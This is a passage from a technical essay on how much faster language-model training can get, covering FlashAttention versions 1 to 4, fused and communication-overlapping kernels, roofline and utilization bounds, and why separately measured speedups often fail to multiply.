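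The first problem was how to divide work among processors. Version 1 assigned each head of each text to one of the chip's 108 processors. This works well for large batches, but two long texts with 16 heads each use only 32 processors and leave 76 idle. Version 2 also splits each text into blocks of queries and assigns them to different processors, an idea that Dao credits to Phil Tillet, the creator of the kernel language Triton.

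A similar problem arose inside each processor, where several groups of 32 threads share the work. Version 1 gave each group a slice of the keys and values, so the groups had only partial results and had to add them up through shared memory, the fast on-chip store that all of a processor's threads can use. Version 2 gives each group a slice of the queries instead, so each group can finish its own rows in the forward pass without exchanging results with the others.

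The new kernel was 1.7 to 3.0 times faster than version 1 on the same chip. It peaked at 230 TFLOPs/s (trillions of operations a second) in the forward pass, 73% of the A100's maximum, and at 63% in the backward pass. Dao also trained models of the GPT-3 type on eight A100s and measured the speed of the whole run in TFLOPs/s per GPU:

| Parameters and text length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 over version 1 |
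| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion, 2k tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.04 |
| 2.7 billion, 2k tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.08 |
| 1.3 billion, 8k tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 1.29 |
| 2.7 billion, 8k tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 1.29 |

So a kernel that was about twice as fast sped up training by 4–8% on short texts and 29% on longer ones. By Amdahl's law, the 29% speedup implies that attention took about 45% of training time on the longer texts with version 1. With version 2 it took about 29% of the time, so doubling the kernel's speed again would have sped up training by only about 17%.

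Dao reports an MFU of 72% for the fastest run. This is generous because the formula doesn't halve the attention FLOPs to account for causal masking. Halving them would lower the figure to about 60%, using the published dimensions of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. The speedups wouldn't change, since the same formula applies to every column.

### Version 3: overlapping the softmax with the matrix units

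NVIDIA's H100, the first widely used Hopper chip, raised peak matrix speed from 312 to 989 TFLOPs/s. Version 2 ran on it without changes but reached at most 335 TFLOPs/s, about a third of the peak. Dao had not used the chip's new instructions, which he expected to bring another 1.5–2× speedup.

*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi et al., 2024) found that the softmax had become slow relative to the matrix multiplications. The H100 can compute only 3.9 trillion exponentials a second, or one for every 256 matrix operations it can perform. The forward pass with d = 128 needs 512 matrix operations per exponential, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. A kernel that computes the two in sequence leaves the matrix units idle for at least a third of the time.

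Hopper's matrix units and its unit for loading data are asynchronous, so a thread can start an operation and do other work until the result arrives. Version 3 uses this to overlap loading, matrix multiplication and softmax. Some threads only load data while others compute. The computing threads form two groups that take turns, so one computes its softmax while the matrix units process the other's blocks. Within each group, the kernel also starts computing the next block's scores before finishing the current block's softmax. In one test, the full kernel ran at 661 TFLOPs/s, compared with 582 without the overlap inside a group and 570 without the separate loading threads.

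Version 3's forward pass was 1.5 to 2.0 times faster than version 2's, as Dao had predicted, and its backward pass was 1.5 to 1.75 times faster. In the July 2024 preprint, Shah and colleagues reported a best speed of 740 TFLOPs/s with 16-bit numbers, or 75% of the H100's peak. By the conference paper later that year, they had reached 840 TFLOPs/s, or 85%. That is about the practical ceiling for the H100, so little was left to gain in the most favorable cases.

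Version 3 can also run the forward pass with 8-bit numbers, which the matrix units process twice as fast, at up to 1.3 PFLOPs/s (a PFLOP is 1,000 TFLOPs). These numbers are coarse, so a few very large entries can ruin the accuracy of the rest. To limit this, the kernel scales each block separately. It also multiplies Q and K by the same random orthogonal matrix, which spreads out the large entries and cancels when the kernel computes QKᵀ. In a test with artificial outliers, the error was 2.6 times smaller than with a simpler 8-bit method, but still almost 50 times larger than with 16-bit numbers. Shah and colleagues left the effect on large training runs for later work. A run with less accurate attention might end at a higher loss, so the 8-bit speed is not yet a speedup for the same job.

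### Version 4: working around units that did not get faster

The B200, from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, raised peak matrix speed again, from 1 to 2.25 PFLOPs/s, but each processor kept the same exponential units and shared memory bandwidth. Zadouri and colleagues call this asymmetric scaling and attribute it to designers giving most of a chip's area and power to the units that matter most.

FlashAttention-4 estimates how many clock cycles each resource needs for one block. A forward block of 256 queries and 128 keys takes 2,048 cycles of matrix multiplication and 2,048 cycles of exponentials. On the H100, the same matrix multiplication would take 4,096 cycles, so the exponentials have gone from taking half as long as the matrix multiplication to taking just as long. In the backward pass, shared memory is the slowest resource. A block of 128 queries and 128 keys needs 3,328 cycles of shared-memory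 traffic and 2,560 cycles of matrix multiplication.

Version 4 computes some of the exponentials in software, on the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add units. To find 2^2.5, for example, it splits the exponent into 2 and 0.5. The factor 2² costs almost nothing, because computers store numbers with a separate power of 2, and the kernel only has to add 2 to it. For the remaining factor, 2^0.5, it uses the approximation

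2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

which gives 1.4141, and hence 5.6564 for 2^2.5. The exact value is 5.6569. The approximation is never off by more than about 0.009%, while rounding to the 16-bit format that follows can shift a number by 0.39%. The software method needs extra registers, the small stores in which threads keep the numbers they are working on. Version 4 therefore uses it for only 10–25% of the entries and leaves the rest to the exponential units.

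The second change is to skip most of the rescaling in the running softmax. Rescaling prevents overflow but does not change the exact result. Version 4 rescales only if the maximum has risen by more than 8, a factor of 2⁸ = 256. In the example, the maximum rises from 2 to 4, so the kernel would keep using 2. The second block then adds 4 + 2 to the sum and 4 × 30 + 2 × 40 to the output, so the result is again 225 ÷ 7.5 = 30.

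For the backward pass, version 4 uses a Blackwell feature that lets two blocks of threads on neighboring processors share one large matrix multiplication, with each block loading only half of one input. One of the five multiplications, for the gradient of the queries, sums over keys that are divided between the two blocks, so they first have to exchange some intermediate results. Even so, the time for shared-memory traffic falls from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, or from 30% more than the matrix work takes to 5% more. The pair also makes half as many additions to main memory.

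The kernel reaches up to 1,613 TFLOPs/s, or 71% of peak. In the forward pass it is 1.1 to 1.3 times faster than cuDNN 9.13, NVIDIA's library of neural-network kernels, and 2.1 to 2.7 times faster than an implementation in Triton. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same techniques, making newer versions of cuDNN about as fast as the kernel.

One improvement was not specific to Blackwell. In causal attention, later tokens attend to more tokens, so some blocks take longer than others. Starting with the longest blocks keeps processors from sitting idle at the end. Zadouri and colleagues measured a 4–8% gain from this ordering on an H200, a Hopper chip, and added it to version 3 as well, so Hopper kernels still had some room for improvement, at least for causal attention.

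### What was left on the B200 after version 4

Six months after the version 4 paper, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), a team from Meta and Colfax Research, reported a faster kernel for the same chip in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. They extend the idea of conditional rescaling by choosing the number to subtract in advance and never rescaling for dense attention, in which every token draws on all the others. They also replace every hardware exponential in the dense-attention kernel with an approximation that takes less compute but is less accurate.

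Their average gain over version 4 was 7.3% across 24 test cases, and the best speed rose from 1,583 to 1,787 TFLOPs/s. The gains were uneven:

| | Forward pass | Backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense attention | 13.0% faster | 10.4% faster |
| Causal attention | 1.5% slower | 8.0% faster |

Language models use causal attention, where the gain over both passes was only 3.1%. Some of the speed also came from a less precise exponential, which can be off by almost 7%. Most of that error cancels in the final division, but the largest relative error in the query gradients was still about six times that of version 4.

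In a profile of the dense forward kernel, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. According to Stashuk and colleagues, removing the remaining idle time would make the kernel only about 3.7% faster. The best speed is 79% of the official peak, probably because the chip runs below its nominal clock speed under heavy load. A large further gain for this kernel on this chip would have to come from fewer matrix operations or ones that take fewer cycles.

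### Why the speedups cannot be multiplied

| Version | Chip | Main bottleneck | Kernel speedup | Highest utilization | Speedup of whole training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2022) | A100 | Main-memory traffic | Up to 7.6× over PyTorch | 25–40% | 1.15× for BERT, 1.7–3.5× for GPT-2 small |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | Other arithmetic, idle processors | 1.7–3.0× over version 1 | 73% | 1.04–1.29× over version 1 |
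| 3 (2024) | H100 | Softmax and matrix work taking turns | 1.5–2.0× over version 2 | 75%, later 85% | Not reported |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | Exponentials, shared memory | 1.1–1.3× over cuDNN 9.13 | 71% | Not reported |

The kernel speedups of 7.6, about 2, 2.0 and 1.3 cannot be multiplied into an overall speedup of almost 40×, because they are not successive. The 1.3 compares version 4 with cuDNN rather than with version 3. Zadouri and colleagues could not have used version 3 as the baseline, because it relies on Hopper instructions that the B200 cannot run. The last factor would be 2.7 with Triton as the baseline and about 1 with the newest cuDNN.

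The ranges cause a second problem. Each maximum comes from a different text length and head size, so multiplying the maxima can overstate the combined speedup. The first two factors multiply to a speedup of up to 15× over standard attention for version 2, but Dao measured 3–10×. With version 3 the product is about 30×, but Shah and colleagues measured 3–16×.

The successive speedups do multiply in Dao's training runs. Throughput for the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 8k tokens rose from 72 to 170 to 220 TFLOPs/s on the same chips. These are speedups of about 2.36 and 1.29 times, which multiply to a total of about 3.06.

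### Gains on one chip and gains from the next

A kernel's speed is the chip's peak speed times utilization, so one can separate the software's contribution from the hardware's. From version 2 on the A100 to version 4 on the B200, the best forward speed rose from 230 to 1,613 TFLOPs/s, a factor of 7.0, while the chips' peak speed rose from 312 to 2,250 TFLOPs/s, a factor of 7.2. Utilization was therefore slightly lower than three years earlier, and the whole increase corresponds to faster chips.

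The software work of those years was still useful. Version 2 reached 73% of peak on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100, and version 3 brought utilization back up. Without a new kernel, attention would have missed out on most of the speed the H100 added. Dao and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that such code might not carry over to other GPU designs. But version 3 mainly restored utilization on a new GPU, whereas versions 1 and 2 made attention several times faster on the A100, which people already had.

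On a fixed chip, the gains shrink quickly. On the A100, version 1 gave a large gain and version 2 gave about 2×, after which matching the best matrix multiplication would have given at most another 1.2×. On the H100, version 3 gained 1.5–2.0×, and tuning later raised its best speed by another 14%. On the B200, version 4 gained 1.1–1.3× over a strong baseline, the next kernel gained 7% on average, and that kernel's best-optimized case had at most 4% left to gain. The baselines differ and there are too few figures to fit a curve, but all three chips show saturation.

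A new chip can also restore the speedup that a faster attention kernel gives the whole run. With version 2, attention took about 29% of the time in Dao's runs with 8k tokens. If such a run moved to the H100, everything except attention might speed up by 3.2×, in line with the chip's peak. Attention with version 2 would speed up by only about 1.5×, so its share of the time would go back up to 47%. Doubling attention's speed would then make the whole run 1.31× faster, instead of 1.17×. This rough estimate is somewhat too high because memory-bound operations would not speed up by 3.2× either.

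So efficiency gains in exact attention with 16-bit numbers have saturated on each chip and resumed on the next. Version 4 still uses tiling, the running softmax and the alternating groups of threads from earlier versions. The room for further gains on a new chip depends on how unevenly its units have improved. If every unit became twice as fast, the old kernel would run twice as fast and leave no lost efficiency for a new version to recover.

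Chip designers can also remove a bottleneck in hardware. NVIDIA describes how the B200's matrix units wait for slow exponentials. The B200's successor, the B300, computes exponentials twice as fast. For the forward block above, that cuts the exponentials from 2,048 cycles to 1,024, well below the matrix time, so version 4's software exponential would save much less time.

Smaller number formats bring back the imbalance between matrix multiplication and exponentials. The B200 multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones, but *Attn-QAT* (2026) reports that using them for the scores made attention at most 1.3 times faster than version 4, because the exponentials took as long as before. *FLAMIA* (2026) starts from the same 4-bit kernel and adds a way to compute exponentials with less work. The B300 multiplies 4-bit matrices 1.5 times as fast as the B200, but *Hardware-Aware FP4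 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that in one test with long texts, attention ran at 2,945 TFLOPs/s on the B300 and 2,998 on the GB200, a version of the B200. The B300 had slightly fewer processors in that comparison, and its memory for intermediate matrix results was no larger. *Attn-QAT* predicts that NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, will multiply matrices faster still but compute ordinary exponentials no faster than the B300.

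## Fused kernels and the limit set by the hardware

Outside attention, much of the work on faster training code has gone into fusion, which saves time by making fewer passes over main memory. Consider three elementwise operations, which treat every number in a table separately: adding a constant, replacing negative numbers with zero and multiplying by a scale factor. Three separate kernels each read the table and write it back, for a total of six passes. A fused kernel reads the table once, does all three operations on the chip and writes the result once, for a total of two. Because memory traffic sets the running time here, the fused kernel is three times as fast.

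Engineers can get that gain only once. If the three operations took 30% of a training step, fusing them cuts that to 10% of the original step time, and the step runs 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25 times as fast. The fused kernel still has to read its input and write its output, and further fusion inside it can't remove those two passes. Merging it into the preceding matrix multiplication could save them as well, but the total speedup could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43×.

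### BERT's training time in 2020

Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, measured where the time went when PyTorch trained one layer of BERT-large on a V100, the NVIDIA training chip before the A100:

| Type of operation | Share of arithmetic | Share of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix multiplication | 99.80% | 61.0% |
| Normalization, including softmax | 0.17% | 25.5% |
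| Elementwise operations | 0.03% | 13.5% |

They explained the imbalance with Amdahl's law: matrix units had sped up only the multiplications.

They fused two neighboring operations if both went through the same entries in the same way, or if the only difference was that one also added up values as it went. They repeated this until no more pairs matched. They fused only simple scaling into the matrix multiplications, because fusing other operations into them was not worthwhile.

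The optimized layer moved about 23% less data. Ivanov and colleagues also timed every feasible way of arranging the data in memory, which made some matrix multiplications up to 52% faster. With both changes, the layer ran 1.30 times faster than in PyTorch, and training all of BERT was 1.19 times faster. Their arrangement came within 6% of an ideal one that ignored whether each operation's output suited the next, so rearranging the data further could gain little.

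In 2022, FlashAttention used the running softmax to merge softmax and the two matrix multiplications around it into one kernel. The rule had left these three operations as separate kernels, and in 2020 fusion could have seemed nearly exhausted in this layer. The remaining opportunities for fusion can therefore depend on the known algorithms as well as on the code.

### Compilers that fuse automatically

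Engineers no longer have to write every fused kernel by hand, because compilers such as Google's XLA, Apache TVM, NVIDIA's nvFuser and PyTorch's torch.compile find and merge operations automatically. According to *Liger Kernel* (Hsu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), torch.compile records the operations of a PyTorch program as a graph, optimizes the graph and turns it into Triton kernels.

XLA already did this well in 2020. In the BERT comparison, it reduced data movement about as much as the hand-designed rule did. Its version of the layer took 8.4 milliseconds, compared with 9.1 for PyTorch's and 7.0 for Ivanov and colleagues'. XLA was slower than the latter partly because it arranged the data less well for matrix multiplication.

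A recent case closely resembles the example of three elementwise operations. *Communication-free Sampling and 4D Hybrid Parallelism for Scalable Mini-batch GNN Training* (2026) describes training a graph neural network, which learns from data about linked items. Each layer used three separate kernels to normalize values, replace negative numbers with zero, and apply dropout (setting random entries to zero). These operations took a noticeable share of the time only after the developers had reduced communication. Merging them with torch.compile shortened training by 6% in one configuration and 4% in another. If the merged kernel was three times as fast, the operations had taken about 9% and 6% of the time. Overlapping communication with computation saved another 3% and 2%.

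### Liger Kernel and Cut Cross-Entropy

Liger Kernel is LinkedIn's open library of Triton kernels for training language models. Hsu and colleagues compared its kernels with standard implementations on an A100. These are approximate results, mostly for the largest sizes they tested:

| Operation | Speedup | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE, which encodes the positions of tokens | 8 | A third |
| RMSNorm, a normalization | 7 | A third |
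| Cross-entropy, which computes the loss from the scores | 3 | A fifth |
| LayerNorm, another normalization | 1.4 | Little change |
| SwiGLU and GeGLU, used in feed-forward blocks | 1 | Five eighths |

Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) sped up by much less when using the whole library. Throughput on four A100s rose by 12% for Gemma, 17% for Phi3, 26% for Qwen2, 27% for Mistral and 43% for Llama 3 8B. A 43% rise in throughput saves 30% of the time, so the replaced operations must have taken at least 30% of Llama's training time. The baseline was Hugging Face's implementation, and torch.compile might have produced some of the same gain.

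SwiGLU and GeGLU ran no faster than before and only saved memory. Cut Cross-Entropy, a kernel for the last layer of a language model, also saves only memory, but far more of it. This layer gives every token a score for every entry in the vocabulary, which comes to 2.1 billion scores for 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's 256,000 entries. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (Wijmans, Huval and colleagues, 2024) found that PyTorch's standard code needed 24 gigabytes to compute the loss from these scores, while Cut Cross-Entropy needed 1 megabyte. Like FlashAttention, it uses tiling and running totals, so it never stores all the scores at once.

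For the loss and its gradient together, the results on an A100 were:

| Method | Memory in megabytes | Milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 | 208 |
| torch.compile | 16,000 | 143 |
| Liger Kernel | 1,474 | 304 |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1,164 | 145 |

Automatic fusion with torch.compile had already produced the whole 1.45x speedup. Cut Cross-Entropy was very slightly slower but used 93% less memory. The gradients alone take up 1,161 megabytes, so no later method can save a noticeable amount of memory here.

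Saving memory can still shorten training if it makes room for a larger batch. In a run with Mistral NeMo, Wijmans and colleagues doubled the batch size and cut training time by 16%, a speedup of 1.19, even though they used a slower version of the kernel. The fast version skips parts of the gradient that are too small to matter in 16-bit arithmetic. This does no harm in fine-tuning, but it worsens results on rare tokens when a model trains from scratch. The slower version avoids this problem. It took 313 milliseconds in the test above, more than twice as long as torch.compile, but the larger batch more than made up for the difference.

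The loss layer had become a problem because FlashAttention and other methods had reduced the memory needed by the rest of the network. The scores then took up 40% of the memory in training Phi 3.5 Mini, 65% for Llama 3 8B and 89% for Gemma 2 2B.

### Kernels that run a whole model

The most extreme form of fusion runs the entire model in a single kernel. *MPK* (2025) calls this a mega-kernel and notes that the compilers of PyTorch, Triton, JAX and TVM cannot produce one. A mega-kernel reduces memory traffic and the number of kernel launches. It also reduces waiting time, because a processor that finishes its share of one operation can start on the next before the slowest processor has finished.

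The gains published so far are for inference. When a model generates text for one user, it processes one token at a time, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. *Fleet* (2026) reports that a hand-written kernel for a Llama model reaches 78% of the H100's memory bandwidth. *ForgeMegakernel* (2026), which presents a general framework for building such kernels, measured 74.6% for the hand-written kernel on the card used in its tests and 74.0% for a kernel built with the framework. The framework's kernel was 1.37 to 1.84 times faster than four existing inference systems. In conventional programs, small operations that read almost no parameters needed 111 to 239 launches per token and took 17–21% of the time. A kernel that already uses 74% of the bandwidth can become at most 1.35 times faster unless it reads fewer bytes.

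Training probably has less to gain from merged kernels. According to *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (2026), a merged kernel helps only when it saves more time than the fixed overhead it adds to each step, and it is not expected to help compute-bound work, such as a large model reading a long prompt. A training step is similar, since it also processes thousands of tokens at once. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe with Regime-Aware Megakernels and Kernel Fusion* (2026) describes parts of a model where the merged kernel is faster only up to a certain batch size. For larger batches, the software switches those parts to a conventional version.

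### Merging communication with computation

Training benefits from kernels that communicate and compute at the same time. When several GPUs split the matrices of one layer, they have to collect each other's data before a multiplication or add up partial results after it. Dividing the multiplication into many small kernels can hide this communication, since each result is sent while the next kernel runs, but *Syncopate* (2026) found that small multiplications leave many processors idle. It recommends overlapping communication and computation inside one kernel.

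*mKernel* (2026) estimates the running time of such a kernel on a chip with S processors, of which c handle communication:

time ≈ max(computation × S ÷ (S − c), transfers within the machine, transfers between machines) + filling and draining + synchronization

Suppose a multiplication takes 100 milliseconds on 132 processors and the transfers take 60. Running one after the other takes 160 milliseconds. If 12 processors handle the transfers while the other 120 multiply, and filling, draining and synchronization take no time, the fused kernel takes 100 × 132 ÷ 120 = 110 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.45. Eliminating communication entirely would save only another 10 milliseconds.

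On some chips, the computation slows down less than this formula predicts. *KOSMOS* (Magro, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested matrix multiplication on 224 of the 256 processors of AMD's MI350X. The formula gives 87.5% of full speed, but the measured average was 93%. The chip runs at its power limit, so when some processors stop multiplying, the others can run at a higher clock speed.

Most fused kernels assign some processors to move data and others to multiply, and keep those roles fixed. The processors that move data then sit idle once they have collected everything, and those that multiply sit idle while the last results are added up. KOSMOS lets processors change roles. In some of its kernels, a processor that has finished its transfers starts multiplying, and in others, a processor with nothing left to multiply helps add up results. Multiplication also begins with the data already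 on the kernel's own GPU, so it need not wait for the first transfer.

For ordinary dense networks using 16-bit numbers, the fused kernels were on average 1.38 times faster than separate kernels on the MI350X and 1.41 times faster on the related MI355X. Changing roles improved on a fixed division by only 2–3%. Llama 3 models of three sizes trained 1.10 to 1.28 times faster than with AMD's standard software.

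The gains were larger for mixture-of-experts networks, in which GPUs must send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts. KOSMOS runs each mixture-of-experts layer as one kernel in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. This sped up single layers by 1.28× to 3.39× and training by 1.29× to 1.83×. Overlapping communication with computation can at most double the speed, so speedups above 2× also include other savings, such as fewer kernel launches. All these tests ran on one machine with eight GPUs, and those of the largest models used only some of the layers. The gains may be smaller or larger when training across many machines.

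### Kernel gains beside end-to-end gains

| Work | Speedup of the part | Speedup of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ivanov and colleagues (2020) | 1.30 for one layer | 1.19 |
| Hsu and colleagues (2024) | 1 to 8 for single kernels | 1.12–1.43 |
| Wijmans and colleagues (2024) | 0.99, or 0.46 for the careful version | 1.19, through a larger batch |
| Magro and colleagues (2026), dense networks | 1.38–1.41 on average | 1.10–1.28 |
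| Magro and colleagues (2026), mixture of experts | 1.28–3.39 for one layer | 1.29–1.83 |

End-to-end gains have not shrunk since 2020, but this is only weak evidence against saturation because the baselines, models and chips all differ. It does fit a pattern in which researchers keep moving to a different part of the training run. Ivanov and colleagues worked on small memory-bound operations, Wijmans and colleagues on the loss layer's memory use, and Magro and colleagues on communication. Within each part, the follow-up gains were small or had a clear limit.

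### The roofline

The hardware also sets a limit on all these parts together. For a single kernel, the roofline model gives the highest speed it can reach:

attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A graph of this speed against arithmetic intensity rises in a straight line and then turns flat, like a roof. In the example with three elementwise operations, each separate kernel performs one operation for every four bytes it moves, at two bytes per number. At the H100's bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes a second, each of these kernels can reach 0.84 TFLOPs/s. The fused kernel performs three operations for the same four bytes and can reach 2.5 TFLOPs/s. Fusion moves a kernel up the slope, but it cannot raise the kernel's speed above the flat part, which large matrix multiplications already reach.

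For a whole run, utilization gives a simpler bound:

largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ utilization

The hardware limit applies as long as the chip, number format and arithmetic stay the same. A run at 40% of peak throughput can become at most 2.5 times faster, which leaves room for at most nine successive speedups of 10%. In practice, matrix multiplication reaches at most 80–85% of peak, which lowers the bound to about 2.0–2.1 times and the number of speedups to seven.

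### A sequence that ends near the ceiling

A well-known example from MIT follows one program almost all the way. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, starts from a plain Python program that needs almost six hours to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an ordinary multi-core computer. The later versions do the same multiplication faster:

| Version | Seconds | Speedup over the version before | Share of peak |
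| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | | Under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| All processor cores in parallel | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks that suit the caches | 1.30 | 2.3 | 12.6% |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23.5% |
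| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 41.7% |

The total speedup is about 53,000×, or almost 16 doublings. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a 2020 article in *Science* by Leiserson and colleagues, reports a similar sequence with a total speedup of about 60,000×. Every version in the table performs the same 137 billion operations, so the hardware allows the last one to become at most 2.4 times faster, or 1.3 doublings. Intel's library for such calculations took 0.41 seconds.

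The sizes of the early gains did not indicate that the sequence would end, and the largest gain, 18×, came fifth. When utilization was 5.4% of peak, a further speedup of at most about 18× was possible, and the remaining versions achieved 7.8×. Utilization is therefore a better guide than past speedups to how much improvement is still possible on a given machine.

### Published utilization

Large training runs start roughly where this sequence ends. In 2022 the PaLM paper put PaLM's utilization at 46% and that of GPT-3, trained two years earlier, at 21%. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) quotes 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Utilization was no higher in several runs from 2026: further training of Qwen3 models on Turkish legal texts (*Mecellem Models*, 2026), a model that generates images and videos (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026), and a family of Romanian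 language models (*Neurograf v1*, 2026).

| Run | Chips | MFU | Largest possible speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 21% | 4.7 |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | 46% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | H100 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6 |
| Qwen3 on legal texts (2026) | Up to 400 H100s | 19–21% | 4.8–5.3 |
| Image and video model (2026) | 256 GB200s | 26% | 3.8 |
| Neurograf, two larger models (2026) | 4 H100s | 42% and 52% | 1.9–2.4 |
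| Beam (2026) | B300 | 21% | 4.8 |

These figures show no steady rise, even though fused kernels have improved throughout. One reason is that the hardware peak they are measured against keeps growing. With AMD's standard software, Llama 3 8B trained at 474 TFLOPs/s on the MI350X, which is more than the peak of an A100 but only 21% of the MI350X's own peak. KOSMOS raised that share to 26%.

Using more GPUs also lowers utilization. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates a loss of 10–15% to communication when 64 GPUs share the parameters. Dividing the layers among four groups of GPUs can lose another 15–25%, because some groups are idle at the start and end of each batch. Very small models have low utilization too. Each step of Neurograf's 160-million-parameter model contains so little arithmetic that kernel launches, synchronization and other fixed overhead take up much of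 the time.

The image and video model's MFU is low partly because MFU excludes recomputation. Recomputation adds about a third to the run's arithmetic, and counting it raises utilization from 26% to 33%. With enough memory to store the intermediate results instead of recomputing them, the run could be up to 1.33 times faster with no faster kernels, so kernels that only save memory can also help.

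Differences of a few points between runs mean little because counting methods vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves out the operations that compare and combine tokens in attention, about 2% of its total. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) includes them. For TPUs, it also divides by only the time the chip spends on the model's arithmetic, so idle time does not lower the result.

Most published figures also leave out time lost to failures. Slow stretches after restarts lowered Beam's average from 21% to 18%. Avoiding them would have sped up its steps by a factor of about 1.17, as much as many of the fused kernels did. Even the 18% covers only the steps that ran, so it excludes the hours when the job stood still. The medians for the legal-text runs exclude time spent saving and testing the model. If a run has an MFU of 40% but stands still for a tenth of the time, its overall utilization is 36%,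 and the bound rises from 2.5× to 2.8×.

### What raises the ceiling

The limit depends on conditions that engineers can change, such as the chip. A new chip has a higher peak speed, but code written for an older one often reaches a smaller share of that peak, as happened with FlashAttention.

Smaller number formats raise a chip's peak speed. AMD's chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but in tests by Magro and colleagues, switching to 8 bits sped up the training of Llama 3 70B by only 1.34× to 1.39×, and the 8B model by about 1.2×. Much of the other work did not become twice as fast. Some data transfers shrank to 33/64 of their former size, because every 32 numbers also share an 8-bit scale factor, but others still used 16 bits. Utilization of the MI355X when training the 70B model fell from 33% of the 16-bit peak to 22% of the 8-bit peak. The largest possible speedup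 from better code therefore grew from 3.0× to 4.5×, even though the run was faster.

With 4-bit numbers, a run's utilization can exceed 100% when measured against the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures utilization this way, with a peak of 2,500 TFLOPs/s per GPU. Its model needs 57.9 billion operations per token, so 100% corresponds to about 43,000 tokens per second on each GPU. As with 8-bit attention, the higher throughput speeds up the same job only if the model reaches the same loss. The gains from smaller formats are also limited, because a 16-bit format can be halved only four times before it reaches a single bit, and 4-bit formats have already used two of those halvings.

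The remaining option is to do less arithmetic. Cut Cross-Entropy does this by skipping negligible parts of the gradient, which reduced the time to compute the loss and gradient from 357 milliseconds to 145. Mixture-of-experts networks and better optimizers reduce the arithmetic of the whole training run.

Faster matrix multiplication would speed up every part of training that depends on it, but OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 has no practical bearing on training, as Maier (2026) also concludes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives an explicit algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to this exponent, but its constant factors are too large for it to be useful on matrices of any practical size.

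## Whether separate gains multiply and survive at larger scale

The hardware ceiling doesn't limit gains from better optimizers and network designs, but researchers usually test these changes one at a time on small models. To estimate the combined gain from published results, one has to multiply speedups that different teams measured on different runs.

Two improvements multiply if each saves the same proportion of the time with or without the other. For example, a change that alone cuts a 100-hour run to 80 hours and another that alone cuts it to 50 multiply if together they cut it to 40.

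### How multiplication can fail

Two methods may remove the same waste, in which case their speedups don't multiply. Suppose a 100-hour run spends 20 hours processing the padding added to short texts. One method joins short texts together, and another sorts texts by length. If either method alone removes all the padding, it cuts the run to 80 hours, a speedup of 1.25×. Multiplying the two speedups gives 1.56×, but the run still takes 80 hours with both methods.

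Two methods can yield less than the product of their separate speedups when one shrinks the part of the run that the other speeds up. If attention takes 40 hours of a 100-hour run, doubling the attention kernel's speed gives a 1.25× speedup. Using a network in which most layers attend only to nearby tokens might instead cut attention to 10 hours, a 1.43× speedup. With both changes, attention takes 5 hours and the run takes 65, so the combined speedup is 1.54×, compared with 1.79× if the two gains multiplied.

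A gain may also depend on the size of the model. Suppose an optimizer speeds up training by 1.4× for a small model but only 1.1× for a large one, and a new kernel speeds up the large model by 1.2×. Multiplying 1.4 by 1.2 gives a predicted speedup of 1.68×, but the large model's speedup is only 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32×.

### Measured combinations

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the product of individual gains with the gain from combining them. They used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the attention-based design of nearly all current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute (total arithmetic operations in training) the network needed to reach the same loss. The network needed 1.17 times as much compute with the older activation function in the feed-forward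 block, 1.44 times as much with an older way to encode token positions, and 1.87 times as much with an older placement of the normalization.

Multiplying the separate gains from four such changes predicts a total gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33× using curves fitted to models of many sizes and 2.7× using individual training runs. The 2.7× figure is probably the fairer comparison because the separate gains also came from individual runs. When Gundlach and colleagues included the earlier switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

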